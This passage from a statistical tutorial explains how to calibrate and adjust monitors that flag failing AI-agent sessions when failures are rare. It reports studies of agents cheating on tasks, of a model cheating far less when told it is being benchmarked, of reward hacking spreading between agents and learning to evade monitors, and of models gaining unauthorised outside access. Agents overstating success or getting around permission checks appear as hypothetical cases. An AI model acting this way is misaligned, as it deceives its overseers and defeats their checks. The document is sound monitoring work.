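In prior shift, also called label shift, the base rate changes but failures and non-failures each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had it. In January, the same model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more patients have it. The real rate may be above 5%, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to underestimate its probability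 in doubtful cases.

If the company knows the new base rate, it can correct for prior shift with the odds formula derived earlier. The formula multiplies the odds of each calibrated risk by about 0.2 if the base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, and by about 5 if it rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| Risk at a base rate of 0.1% | Risk at 0.02% | Risk at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
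| 2.5% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 33% |
| 50% | 17% | 83% |

If the failure rate fell to 0.02%, a company that kept using the old predicted risks would review sessions with a real risk of only 0.1%, spending $50 on each to prevent an expected loss of $10. It should correct the risks or, equivalently, raise its cut-off on the old risks from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

### Changes that the formula does not correct

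The base rate can also change because the mix of sessions changes. Suppose 10% of sessions are database migrations, which fail 0.55% of the time, and the others fail 0.05% of the time. The base rate is 0.1%. If migrations grow to 30% of sessions, the base rate doubles to 0.2%, but a migration is no riskier than before. A monitor that accounts for task type already gives the right risks, and doubling the odds would make them twice as high as they should be.

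Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the risk for any given input stays the same. Lipton and colleagues argue that prior shift is plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and that covariate shift is plausible when the inputs cause the outcome. A monitor's inputs are usually of both kinds, because they include the task, which comes before the failure, and the traces the failure leaves.

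Failures can also start to look different. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Adjusting the base rate cannot correct the score of a failure that now looks harmless.

### How much base rates vary between agents

An agent's failure rate depends on the model behind it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on tasks, averaged over 25 test scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The odds of cheating were about five times as high for Fable 5.2 as for Astra.

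If that ratio applied to the company's failures, switching its agents from Astra to Fable 5.2 would turn a 1% risk into about 5%. But these rates come from test scenarios rather than ordinary use, and they are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Instructions can affect the cheating rate as much as the choice of model does. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest of three prompts reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, which is also about a fivefold change in odds. However, four of the models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions.

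Models may also behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added a line telling Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A low failure rate in tests may therefore not hold in real use.

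Failure rates can also rise suddenly when agents share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with networks of 256 agents and found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If failures spread like this, the company may learn little more about the base rate from 25 failures in five outbreaks than from five independent failures.

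### Estimating the base rate from the share of flagged sessions

The company sees every week's scores immediately, but labels take time and money. The confusion-matrix method estimates a new base rate from the scores alone. It uses the monitor's recall r and false-alarm rate f, measured on earlier labelled data. If the new base rate is θ, the expected share of flagged sessions is

a = rθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (a − f) / (r − f).

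This is the same calculation as the correction for reviewers' errors, with the monitor in place of the reviewer. Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of classes. They record how often each pair of predicted and true classes occurs in the old data, then find the change in class rates that would produce the mix of predictions in the new data. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the monitor must flag failures and non-failures at different rates.

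The monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 10,890 sessions a week, as before. If the base rate falls to 0.02%, the monitor flags 10,178. The flagged share falls from 1.089% to 1.018%, and the formula correctly returns 0.02%.

### The expectation–maximisation method

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the predicted probabilities instead of yes/no flags. It is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. The company would:

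1. Start with the base rate at which the scores were calibrated.
2. Use the odds formula to convert every session's risk to the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the converted risks and use the result as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For example, suppose that the monitor sorts sessions into three groups. The base rate was 0.1% in the calibration week and has since fallen to 0.02%:

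| Score | Sessions in the calibration week | Failures among them | Calibrated risk | Sessions this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,599 | 600 | 37.5% | 1,120 |
| Middle | 9,291 | 300 | 3.2% | 9,058 |
| Low | 989,110 | 100 | 0.01% | 989,822 |

Applying the old risks to this week's sessions predicts about 813 failures, so the first new estimate of the failure rate is 0.081%. This is too high because the risks assume the old base rate. The next round lowers every session's odds to match 0.081% and predicts about 688 failures. The estimate eventually settles at 200 failures, the correct number.

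Convergence is slow when failures are rare. In this example, the estimate is still about 480 failures after five rounds and 255 after twenty, and it takes more than 30 rounds to come within 10% of the right answer. Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds in their main experiment, where the rarer class made up at least 10% of cases. Stopping after five rounds here would give a base rate more than twice the real one.

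In that experiment, which used a neural network trained on balanced data, EM estimated 14.7% on average when the true base rate was 10%, and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. When the true base rate was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and the confusion-matrix method 80.9%. Both methods' estimates were too close to the training rate of 50%, which Saerens and colleagues attribute to a bias in the network.

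EM therefore depends on good calibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) compared it with two newer methods, one of them by Lipton and colleagues. EM did better than both across a range of datasets when the scores were first calibrated with a method that includes an adjustment for each class, which with two classes is much like logistic recalibration. The paper also proved that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a lower peak, as Saerens and colleagues had considered possible.

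*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few labels can help more than this correction. In its test, EM made an AI failure detector's decisions worse, as a later section describes.

### Why these methods are fragile for rare failures

Suppose the monitor flags 1.2% of sessions one week. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the estimated base rate is 0.22%, so failures seem to have doubled. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

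| True false-alarm rate | Base rate if 1.2% of sessions are flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.34% |
| 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.2% | 0% |

A new customer whose harmless sessions have unusual logs could easily raise the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is much less sensitive to recall. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, it would rise only from 0.22% to 0.25%.

The formula can give a negative base rate if the monitor flags less than 1% of sessions. Replacing it with zero would be dangerous, because the odds formula would then give every session a risk of zero and the company would stop reviewing them.

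To estimate a base rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the company would need to measure the false-alarm rate on about 310,000 labelled harmless sessions. It could get the same precision by labelling 25,000 random sessions and counting the failures. To label fewer sessions, it could use a month with a known base rate as a baseline and attribute any later change in the flagged share to a change in the failure rate. With a million sessions a week, random variation adds little error, but the company has to assume that harmless sessions have not changed.

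EM has the same weakness. In the three-group example, the high-scoring group shrank by about 480 sessions when failures became rarer. If another 480 harmless sessions (fewer than one in 2,000) had scored high that week, EM would have estimated a base rate of about 0.097% and missed nearly all of the drop.

Lipton and colleagues' error bound is also much weaker when one class is rare. For a perfect classifier, it grows with the inverse square of the rarest class's share. At a base rate of 0.1%, the bound applies only with more than about 1.7 billion labelled cases from the original population. Actual errors can be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the company can't rely on the bound to show that they are.

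The flagged share carries almost no information about the rate of the rarest failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. A second scan of those transcripts found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Four more incidents would have changed the flagged share by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

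### Using labels from reviews and audits

The sessions the company already reviews provide a better signal. In the earlier audit example, reviewers check the 5,000 highest-scoring sessions each week and find 500 failures, about half of the total. If they find only 100 one week and the monitor still catches half of all failures, there were about 200 failures that week, a base rate of 0.02%. A count of 100 varies randomly by only about 10 either way, so a drop this large is obvious within a week.

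This estimate does not depend on the false-alarm rate, because reviewers have already removed the false alarms. However, if the monitor's recall drops, reviewers will find fewer failures even if the failure rate has not changed. Only an audit of unflagged sessions can reveal such a drop.

The audit is much less precise than the reviewers' count. With 2,000 audits a week, sampled at rates that rise with the score, the estimate of 500 missed failures has a standard error of about 320. Pooling four weeks reduces it to about 160. The company can therefore use the reviewers' count to respond quickly and the audit to check, over a month or so, whether recall has changed.

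### Separate base rates for each group

An overall failure rate can be wrong for every agent it covers. Suppose agent A runs 80% of the sessions and fails in 0.05% of them, while agent B runs the other 20% and fails in 0.3%. The overall rate is 0.1%, twice A's rate and a third of B's. If the monitor's predictions don't account for which agent ran a session, the company should halve the odds for A's sessions and triple them for B's. A session with a predicted risk of 0.4% then has a real risk of about 0.2% if it belongs to A and 1.2% if it belongs to B, so only B's session is worth reviewing.

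With separate rates for A and B, the company also would not have to adjust anything when the mix of sessions changes. If B's share grows to half of all sessions, the overall base rate rises to 0.175%, although neither agent has changed. Raising every session's odds to match that overall rate would make A's odds 3.5 times too high and leave B's too low.

The drawback is that each group has fewer failures. The company can compensate by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall rate. Suppose it audits 5,000 random sessions from a new agent and finds 12 failures, when five would be expected at the overall rate. The raw estimate is 2.4 times the overall rate. If the company thinks new agents usually have failure rates within a factor of two of the overall rate, that belief carries about as much weight as seeing eight failures where eight were expected. The adjusted ratio is (12 + 8) /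 (5 + 8), or about 1.5.

Grouping sessions is useful when the company knows which group a session belongs to before it ends. Good ways to group them are by the model behind the agent, the version of its instructions, the customer and the type of task. Vaid's results suggest also grouping by whether an agent shares a workspace with one that recently failed. If the monitor already uses one of these facts, its scores may account for some of the difference between groups, so the company should compare each group's observed failures with the number the monitor predicts, rather than relying only on raw failure rates.

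### A prior with stated uncertainty

The company usually has some idea of the base rate before it collects new labels. It can express this as a prior, meaning a range of plausible rates, and then update it with the new labels. Suppose past weeks suggest a rate of 0.1%, probably correct to within a factor of two. This prior is roughly equivalent to eight failures in 8,000 random sessions. If a new audit of 10,000 random sessions finds two failures, the combined estimate is (8 + 2) / (8,000 + 10,000), or 0.056%, with a 95% range of about 0.027% to 0.095%. The audit alone would give 0.02%, with a range of about 0.002% to 0.072%.

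Older evidence should count for less. One simple method is to multiply the stored numbers of failures and sessions by 0.8 each week before adding the new ones. This smooths out random variation but responds slowly to sudden changes. If the base rate fell from 0.1% to 0.02%, the estimate would still be about 0.046% five weeks later. The company should therefore widen the prior as soon as it changes the agent's model or instructions. It could use Gray Swan's rates to guess which way the base rate will move, but they are too uncertain to replace an audit.

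To decide about one session, the company can average the risk over the plausible base rates. Suppose the base rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.02%. A session with a 2% risk at the higher rate has a 0.4% risk at the lower one. The average is 1.2%, so the company should review it. In a report for a manager, the range of 0.4% to 2% is more honest than the average.

When the company is unsure of the base rate, overestimating it usually costs less than underestimating it. Choosing between 0.02% and 0.1% changes the decision only for sessions with an old risk between 0.5% and 2.5%. If the company assumes 0.1% when the real rate is 0.02%, it wastes at most about $40 on each of those reviews. If it assumes 0.02% when the real rate is 0.1%, it misses savings of up to about $195 on each session it skips. This assumes reviewers have time for the extra sessions.

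### Telling prior shift from other changes

Under prior shift, the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same at every cut-off, so different cut-offs should give the same estimate of the base rate. Suppose a stricter cut-off has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the week when the monitor flagged 1.2% of sessions, the usual cut-off gave a base rate of 0.22%. If that were right, about 0.23% of sessions would score above the stricter cut-off. If only 0.16% did, the stricter cut-off would give a base rate of 0.1%, and the extra flags at the usual cut-off would probably be false alarms.

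General tests for a change in the scores can miss a change in the rate of rare failures. Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing old and new predictions with a standard test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million sessions per week, that gap must be at least about 0.19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. In the three-group example, a fivefold fall in the failure rate produces a gap of only 0.07 points. Directly comparing the share of sessions flagged each week would detect the fall, because the difference of 712 sessions is about five times the random variation.

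Saerens and colleagues propose a likelihood-ratio test that compares how well the old and new base rates fit the scores. In their simulations, it detected every change of at least 10 percentage points and raised no false alarms in ten tests without a change. But it assumes that only the base rate can have changed, so a new kind of harmless session could also produce a significant result.

Labels make the diagnosis more reliable. If the only change is a prior shift, the calibration intercept moves, while the calibration slope and the AUROC stay about the same. These patterns suggest different responses:

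| What the company observes | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Caught and missed failures change by the same factor | Prior shift | Update the base rate |
| The overall failure rate changes, but the rate within each group does not | A different mix of agents or tasks | Use separate base rates |
| Flags increase, but confirmed failures do not | Harmless sessions look more suspicious | Label some of the new false alarms and refit the map |
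| The ranking is as good as before, but the slope has changed | The scores have become more or less extreme | Refit the intercept and slope |
| Reviewers catch fewer failures, but audits find more | Failures look different | Retrain the monitor |

The last pattern can take weeks to confirm. Suppose reviewers find 250 failures instead of 500. If the base rate has halved, the monitor is missing about 250 failures, but if it now misses half of the failures it used to catch, it is missing about 750. One week of audits, with a standard error of about 320, cannot reliably distinguish these cases, but four weeks usually can. Until then, the company should not lower its base-rate estimate just because reviewers are finding fewer failures. If the monitor is missing more of them, a lower estimate would reduce the number of reviews when the company needs more.

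### When to retrain

Prior shift alone does not justify retraining, because the correction is exact if the original scores were right. Retraining would cost money and require a new calibration map, and there may not yet be enough recent failures to fit one.

The case for retraining is much stronger when the ranking has become worse. If the top 5,000 sessions used to contain 50% of all failures and now contain 40%, and there are still 1,000 failures a week, the company misses another 100 a week and loses about $1 million a week as a result. It should retrain if a new monitor could recover enough of that loss to pay for itself. Retraining requires labelled examples of the failures that the old monitor missed, not just more of the ones it caught.

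Sometimes recall falls because the mix of failures has changed. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of overstated successes and 20% of file deletions. If each kind makes up half of the failures, its recall is 50%. If deletions grow to three quarters of the failures, recall falls to 35%, even though failures of each kind look the same as before.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method for this kind of change that does not require retraining the model. The method treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and uses unlabelled data to estimate how common each subclass has become. For rare failures, these estimates would be even less reliable than estimates of the overall base rate, because each subclass is rarer still. The company would do better to record the type of every confirmed failure and track the types separately. Reweighting the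 types can correct the predicted risks, but a monitor that cannot distinguish most deletions from harmless sessions still needs retraining.

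## Testing calibration when failures are few

Before the company relies on its corrected risks, it should test them on labelled sessions that it did not use for training or recalibration. The usual summary measures average over all sessions, so when 999 in 1,000 sessions are harmless, a monitor can score well while being badly wrong about the risky ones.

### Expected calibration error

If band b of predicted probabilities holds n_b of the n cases, the formula for the expected calibration error (ECE) described earlier is

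ECE = sum over bands of (n_b / n) × |observed failure rate − mean predicted risk|.

Suppose the monitor gives 1,000 of the million sessions a risk of 50%, and only 10% of them fail. It predicts 500 failures in this group and 100 occur. But the group makes up only 0.1% of all sessions, so the error adds 0.001 × 0.4, or 0.0004, to the ECE. A model that gives every session a risk of 0.1% has an ECE of zero if 0.1% of sessions fail, but a company that relied on it would review nothing and lose $10 million a week.

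ECE also does not depend on the escalation threshold. The overestimate above costs nothing if the only choice is whether to review, because 10% and 50% are both far above the 0.5% threshold. Suppose instead that the monitor assigns a risk of 0.1% to 10,000 sessions whose real risk is 5%. This error adds about 0.0005 to the ECE, nearly the same as the overestimate did. But those sessions contain half of all failures, and leaving them unreviewed because 0.1% is below the threshold costs the company $4.5 million a week.

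Many analysts use ten probability bands of equal width. Thresholds of 0.5%, 1% and 6.25% then all fall in the lowest band, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the higher bands may hold so few cases that their errors are very noisy or impossible to compute. *TCE* (2023) compared five algorithms on a severely imbalanced dataset. Several had a low expected calibration error (ECE), but a measure based on statistical tests indicated that none was well calibrated.

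ECE does detect gross errors, such as those after undersampling, where Liu measured an ECE of 0.395. Small values are also informative when converted into money. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove that the ECE, calculated without merging different predictions into bands, sets an upper limit on the savings from interpreting the same scores better. For this company, the limit is the ECE times $10,000 per session, so with an ECE of 0.0005, avoidable losses could be as high as $5 million a week.

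### The Brier score and its alternatives

The model that gives every session a risk of 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.001 − 0.001², or 0.000999, which looks excellent because 0 is perfect. The three-group monitor from the last section, which can catch 90% of failures with a 1% false-alarm rate, scores 0.000765. Van Calster and colleagues describe a scaled version that makes the difference easier to see. It divides a model's score by the constant model's score and subtracts the result from 1, so the constant model gets 0 and the three-group monitor gets 0.23.

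*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that an error in a predicted probability adds only its square to the expected Brier score, whatever the real risk. In the earlier example, the overestimate for 1,000 sessions therefore adds 0.00016, and the underestimate for 10,000 sessions adds 0.000024. The harmless overestimate adds almost seven times as much to the score as the underestimate, which costs $4.5 million a week.

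Brier scores from different populations are not comparable. In one of Hoessly's simulated populations, predictions that were all 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect predictions in another population scored 0.168.

*The problem with the Brier score* objects that the score barely penalises forecasts of zero. If the real risk is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 0.3%. This is a problem with how the score ranks two wrong forecasts. The true probability still gets the best score on average, so the paper goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the Brier score to evaluate forecasts.

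Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, faced this problem with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They propose a family of measures with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. One member, the Itakura–Saito loss, assigns an estimate p of a real probability q an error of

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

When the true failure probability q is small, a tenfold overestimate raises expected log loss by about 6.7q above its minimum, and a tenfold underestimate raises it by about 1.4q. Log loss therefore penalises the overestimate about five times as heavily as the underestimate, while squared error penalises it 100 times as heavily.

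In the experiments, the best estimation method depended on the penalty. A method with less bias often did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and one that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. The measure requires the true probabilities, so it suits simulations better than a company's audit.

### A test in bands around the threshold

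A more useful test compares predicted and observed failures in narrow bands on either side of the threshold. The company already reviews every session with a predicted risk above 0.5%, so it has labels for those sessions. Suppose that for one week it also spends $500,000 to audit 10,000 random sessions below the threshold, 4,000 of them in the band just under it.

| Predicted risk | Sessions | Labelled | Failures predicted among labelled | Failures found | Found / predicted (95% interval) |
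|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | 969,500 | 6,000 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 (0.1 to 4.0) |
| 0.25% to 0.5% | 15,000 | 4,000 | 14 | 32 | 2.3 (1.6 to 3.2) |
| 0.5% to 1% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 56 | 68 | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) |
| 1% to 6.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 150 | 141 | 0.9 (0.8 to 1.1) |
| 6.25% to 50% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 240 | 222 | 0.9 (0.8 to 1.0) |
| Above 50% | 300 | 300 | 210 | 120 | 0.6 (0.5 to 0.7) |

The first four intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare events. For k failures, the lower limit is half the 2.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5th percentile of one with 2k + 2. For 32 failures, the limits are 21.9 and 45.2. The last two bands have higher risks, so they need exact binomial intervals.

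The monitor's expensive error is underestimating risk just below the review threshold. Sessions there fail about 0.8% of the time, with an interval from 0.55% to 1.13%, so the company should be reviewing them. Each skipped review costs it $30 on average, or $450,000 a week. The monitor also overestimates the highest risks, but the company reviews those sessions anyway. That error would matter if the company automatically shut down sessions with a predicted risk above 50%.

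With six bands, there is up to a 26% chance that at least one interval excludes a ratio of 1 even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated, so one narrow miss is weak evidence of miscalibration. But if the true expected count were 14, the company would find 32 or more failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests.

### What the overall measures miss

Summary statistics for the same data look excellent. After scaling up the audited bands, the company estimates 994 failures in the week, and the monitor predicted 999. The ECE over the six bands is 0.0002. The calibration intercept is about −0.01 and the slope is about 0.91.

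The company gets these two numbers by fitting an intercept shift and a logistic recalibration, as described earlier, to the test labels. They measure different errors, so a model can have a slope near 1 and still predict risks that are too low overall. Van Calster and colleagues tested an ovarian tumour model with an AUROC of 0.91 and a slope of 0.93, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. An error confined to one band won't show up in either number if errors in other bands offset it.

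The company can detect the error by calculating net benefit at several cut-offs while keeping the exchange rate at 199 false alarms per failure. At the intended cut-off of 0.5%, reviewers see 551 failures and 14,949 false alarms, for a net benefit of 476 per million sessions. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25% raises the net benefit to 521. The difference of 45 is worth about $450,000 a week, the same loss that the table showed. If the risks were calibrated, no other cut-off would have a higher net benefit than 0.5%, except by chance.

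These overall figures require sampling weights, because the company labelled every high-risk session but few low-risk ones. Without weights, the sample has 585 failures against 672 predicted, and the monitor seems to overestimate risk by 15%. But within a band, the company can compare the unweighted counts, as long as every session in the band had the same chance of selection.

Weighting removes the bias, but the audit found only two failures in the lowest band, and after weighting these represent about 323 failures. Allowing for chance in that band alone, the weekly total could be anywhere from about 710 to 1,840.

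### Plotting calibration on a log-odds scale

A reliability diagram plots observed failure rates against predicted risks, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues consider this plot, drawn with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. But on axes that run from 0 to 100% over 10 centimetres, the 0.5% threshold is half a millimetre from the corner, so miscalibration near it is hard to see.

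Log-odds axes solve this by placing risks of 0.05% and 0.5% as far apart as risks of 0.5% and 5%. They also make the cause of an error easier to recognise. An uncorrected change in the base rate moves every point up or down by the same distance, and overconfidence tilts the line through them. In the worked example, the point just below the threshold would sit well above the diagonal, the point for the highest risks well below it, and the other four close to it.

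A band with no failures has no finite log-odds, so the plot should show only its upper limit.

Bands with equal numbers of sessions, a common default, would combine the 100,000 riskiest sessions into one point, mixing risks below 0.25% with risks above 50%.

### Bias in binned estimates

Sorting predictions into bins can make calibration look too good, because mistakes within a bin cancel, but it also creates a second error that works in the opposite direction. Kumar, Liang and Ma (*Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, 2019) prove that the true calibration error of binned predictions is never higher than that of the original predictions, and they construct a case where the binned error is 0 but the original error is at least 0.49. For a recalibrated image classifier, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large.

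The second error comes from chance and makes calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a model correctly gives every session a risk very close to 0.1%, and the company tests it on 10,000 random sessions split into ten equal bins. Each bin should contain one failure on average, but many will contain none or two. The estimated ECE will average about 0.0007, more than three times the ECE of the flawed monitor in the worked example.

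Kumar and colleagues study a correction for squared calibration error that originated in weather forecasting. For a bin with n_b labelled cases, a predicted risk of s and an observed rate of y, it replaces (s − y)² with

(s − y)² − y(1 − y) / (n_b − 1).

The subtracted term estimates how much of the gap is due to chance. For the band just below the company's threshold, the correction reduces the estimated error only from 0.45 to 0.43 percentage points. In the lowest band, the corrected value is slightly negative, so chance could explain the whole gap. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with the correction, the number of labels needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins.

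Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They suggest using as many of these bins as possible while the observed rate still rises from each bin to the next. However, their test data imitated common image classifiers. For rare failures, equal-sized bins have the same drawback as in the plots, since nearly every decision falls in the top bin. It is better to use bins with roughly equal numbers of expected failures and edges at the thresholds.

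### How many failures a test needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend validating a model on data with at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. Smaller tests can mislead, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows with 100 simulated calibration curves for a model whose predictions were exactly right. Each curve used 100 patients, about 43 of whom had the event, and the curves scattered widely around the diagonal.

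The company's test had 585 failures, far more than these rules require, but only two came from the 97% of sessions with the lowest risks. Meeting a rule based on the total number of failures therefore doesn't guarantee a good test near the threshold. If sessions in the band just below the threshold really had the predicted risk of 0.35%, the company would need to label about 16,000 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that their risk was under 0.5%.

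*External validation of clinical prediction models* found simulation more reliable than rules of thumb for choosing a sample size. The company can treat its predicted risks as true, generate random outcomes for a planned sample, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the resulting intervals are too wide to support a decision about the threshold, the company needs more labels in that band.

### Groups with opposite errors

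Calibration within a band can still hide errors. Suppose that 10,000 sessions have a predicted risk of 0.4% and that 40 of them fail, exactly as predicted. Half are coding sessions and half are web-browsing sessions:

| Type | Sessions | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Observed rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5,000 | 20 | 5 | 0.1% (0.03% to 0.23%) |
| Browsing | 5,000 | 20 | 35 | 0.7% (0.49% to 0.97%) |
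| Both | 10,000 | 40 | 40 | 0.4% (0.29% to 0.54%) |

The company reviews none of these sessions because 0.4% is below its threshold. Reviewing the browsing sessions would save $20 each on average, or $100,000 in total. No change to the threshold can achieve this, because the two types have the same score.

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem grouping loss, which is the variation in real risk among cases with the same predicted risk. They divide the avoidable loss from decisions into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping. Recalibration removes the first part, as does adjusting the threshold if risk rises with the score. The second part remains until the model uses more information about each case. The constant model from the start of this section is the extreme example, with no miscalibration and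 a very large grouping loss.

They also derive a lower bound on the cost of grouping from the variance of the real risks, but at this base rate it is too weak to be useful. For the sessions in the table, the bound is about five cents per session, while the actual average is $10. The bound is this low because the same variance could come from a handful of sessions that were certain to fail, and missing those few would cost far less in total.

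Comparing predicted and observed failures within each group, as recommended earlier, can reveal such errors. Van Calster and colleagues, for example, plot calibration separately by menopausal status. A company should choose its groups before looking at the results, because among 20 well-calibrated groups, one is likely to fail a 95% test by chance. The company can then correct the odds for a group with a clear error, or give the monitor the missing information and retrain it.

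### Measures for unknown decisions

Rossellini and colleagues recently proposed cutoff calibration error to try to guarantee good decisions without knowing which threshold people will use. This error is the largest gap between predicted and observed failures over any continuous range of predicted risks, divided by the total number of cases. In the worked example, the largest gap is for risks above 1%, where the monitor predicted 600 failures and 483 occurred, so the error is about 0.00012.

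They prove that the avoidable loss is at most twice this figure, provided that correcting the scores keeps them in the same order. For this company, the limit is $2.3 million a week, and the actual loss was $450,000.

They also prove that a sample can measure cutoff error reliably, which is not true of ECE in general. But their margin of error at 95% confidence is about 22 divided by the square root of the number of labels. With a million labels, the margin would still be 0.022, while a model that always predicts zero has a cutoff error of only 0.001. Actual sampling errors are much smaller than this worst case, but the proven margin is too wide to be useful to the company.

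Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that the best correction may reorder the scores. For instance, medium scores might be riskier than high ones if the monitor misreads one type of failure. Their measure randomly rounds each prediction to a nearby point on a grid, then estimates how much a decision-maker could lose by trusting the rounded values. They set the grid spacing to roughly match this loss. In their experiments, the measure still tracked losses when the best correction reordered the scores, while cutoff error did not.

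The guarantee covers any decision with bounded stakes, as long as the decision-maker rounds predictions in the same way. Rare failures again make it hard to use, because the measurement error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, the error is on the order of 1%, twice the company's threshold. These measures are most useful to a supplier who does not know how customers will use its probabilities. A company that knows its costs learns more from testing the bands where its decisions change.

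### When the test finds no failures

If none of n random sessions is a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. Zero failures in 3,000 audits therefore give an upper bound of about 0.1%. That still allows about 1,000 failures in a million sessions, the full number that the company expects in a week.

Whether such a bound is good enough depends on what a failure would cost. To justify leaving a group of sessions unreviewed, the bound should be below the escalation threshold:

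| Cost of a missed failure | Threshold for a $50 review | Audits needed, with no failures | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 600 | $30,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | $300,000 |
| $10 million | 0.0005% | 600,000 | $30 million |

The calculation is valid only if reviewers recognise every failure and sessions fail independently. If reviewers miss half of the failures, the bound doubles. If failures spread between agents that share a workspace, 3,000 sessions from a few workspaces provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones. The bound applies only to the group's average failure rate, so the rate in a small, risky subgroup could be higher.

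The company should report the result as a bound, for example "no failures in 3,000 random audits, so the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence". Entering either 0% or 0.1% as the predicted risk would imply that the company knows the rate more precisely than it does.

### Evidence from precursors and extrapolation

Less severe events can provide evidence about failures that are too rare to observe. Suppose an agent tried to delete protected data in 12 of the 3,000 audited sessions, and the permission system stopped it each time. The rate of attempts is 0.4%, with an interval from 0.21% to 0.70%. If separate tests show that the permission system fails once in 1,000 attempts, the estimated rate of successful deletions is four per million sessions.

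This estimate assumes that the permission system works as well against real attempts as it did in the tests, and that every deletion starts with an attempt reviewers would recognise. An agent that found a way around the permission system would violate both assumptions. The company should report the two rates separately so readers can judge the second one.

Parulekar and Liu use the same kind of multiplication to estimate how often small language models produce a particular rare token (a piece of text). Their method fits a distribution to the model's internal activations. It then defines a series of intermediate levels leading to the rare outcome, estimates the probability of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies these probabilities. The estimate can be wrong if the fitted distribution differs from the real one.

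Another approach makes failures more common during testing, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Each estimate applies to a given query, so a company would still need to know which queries its agents will receive.

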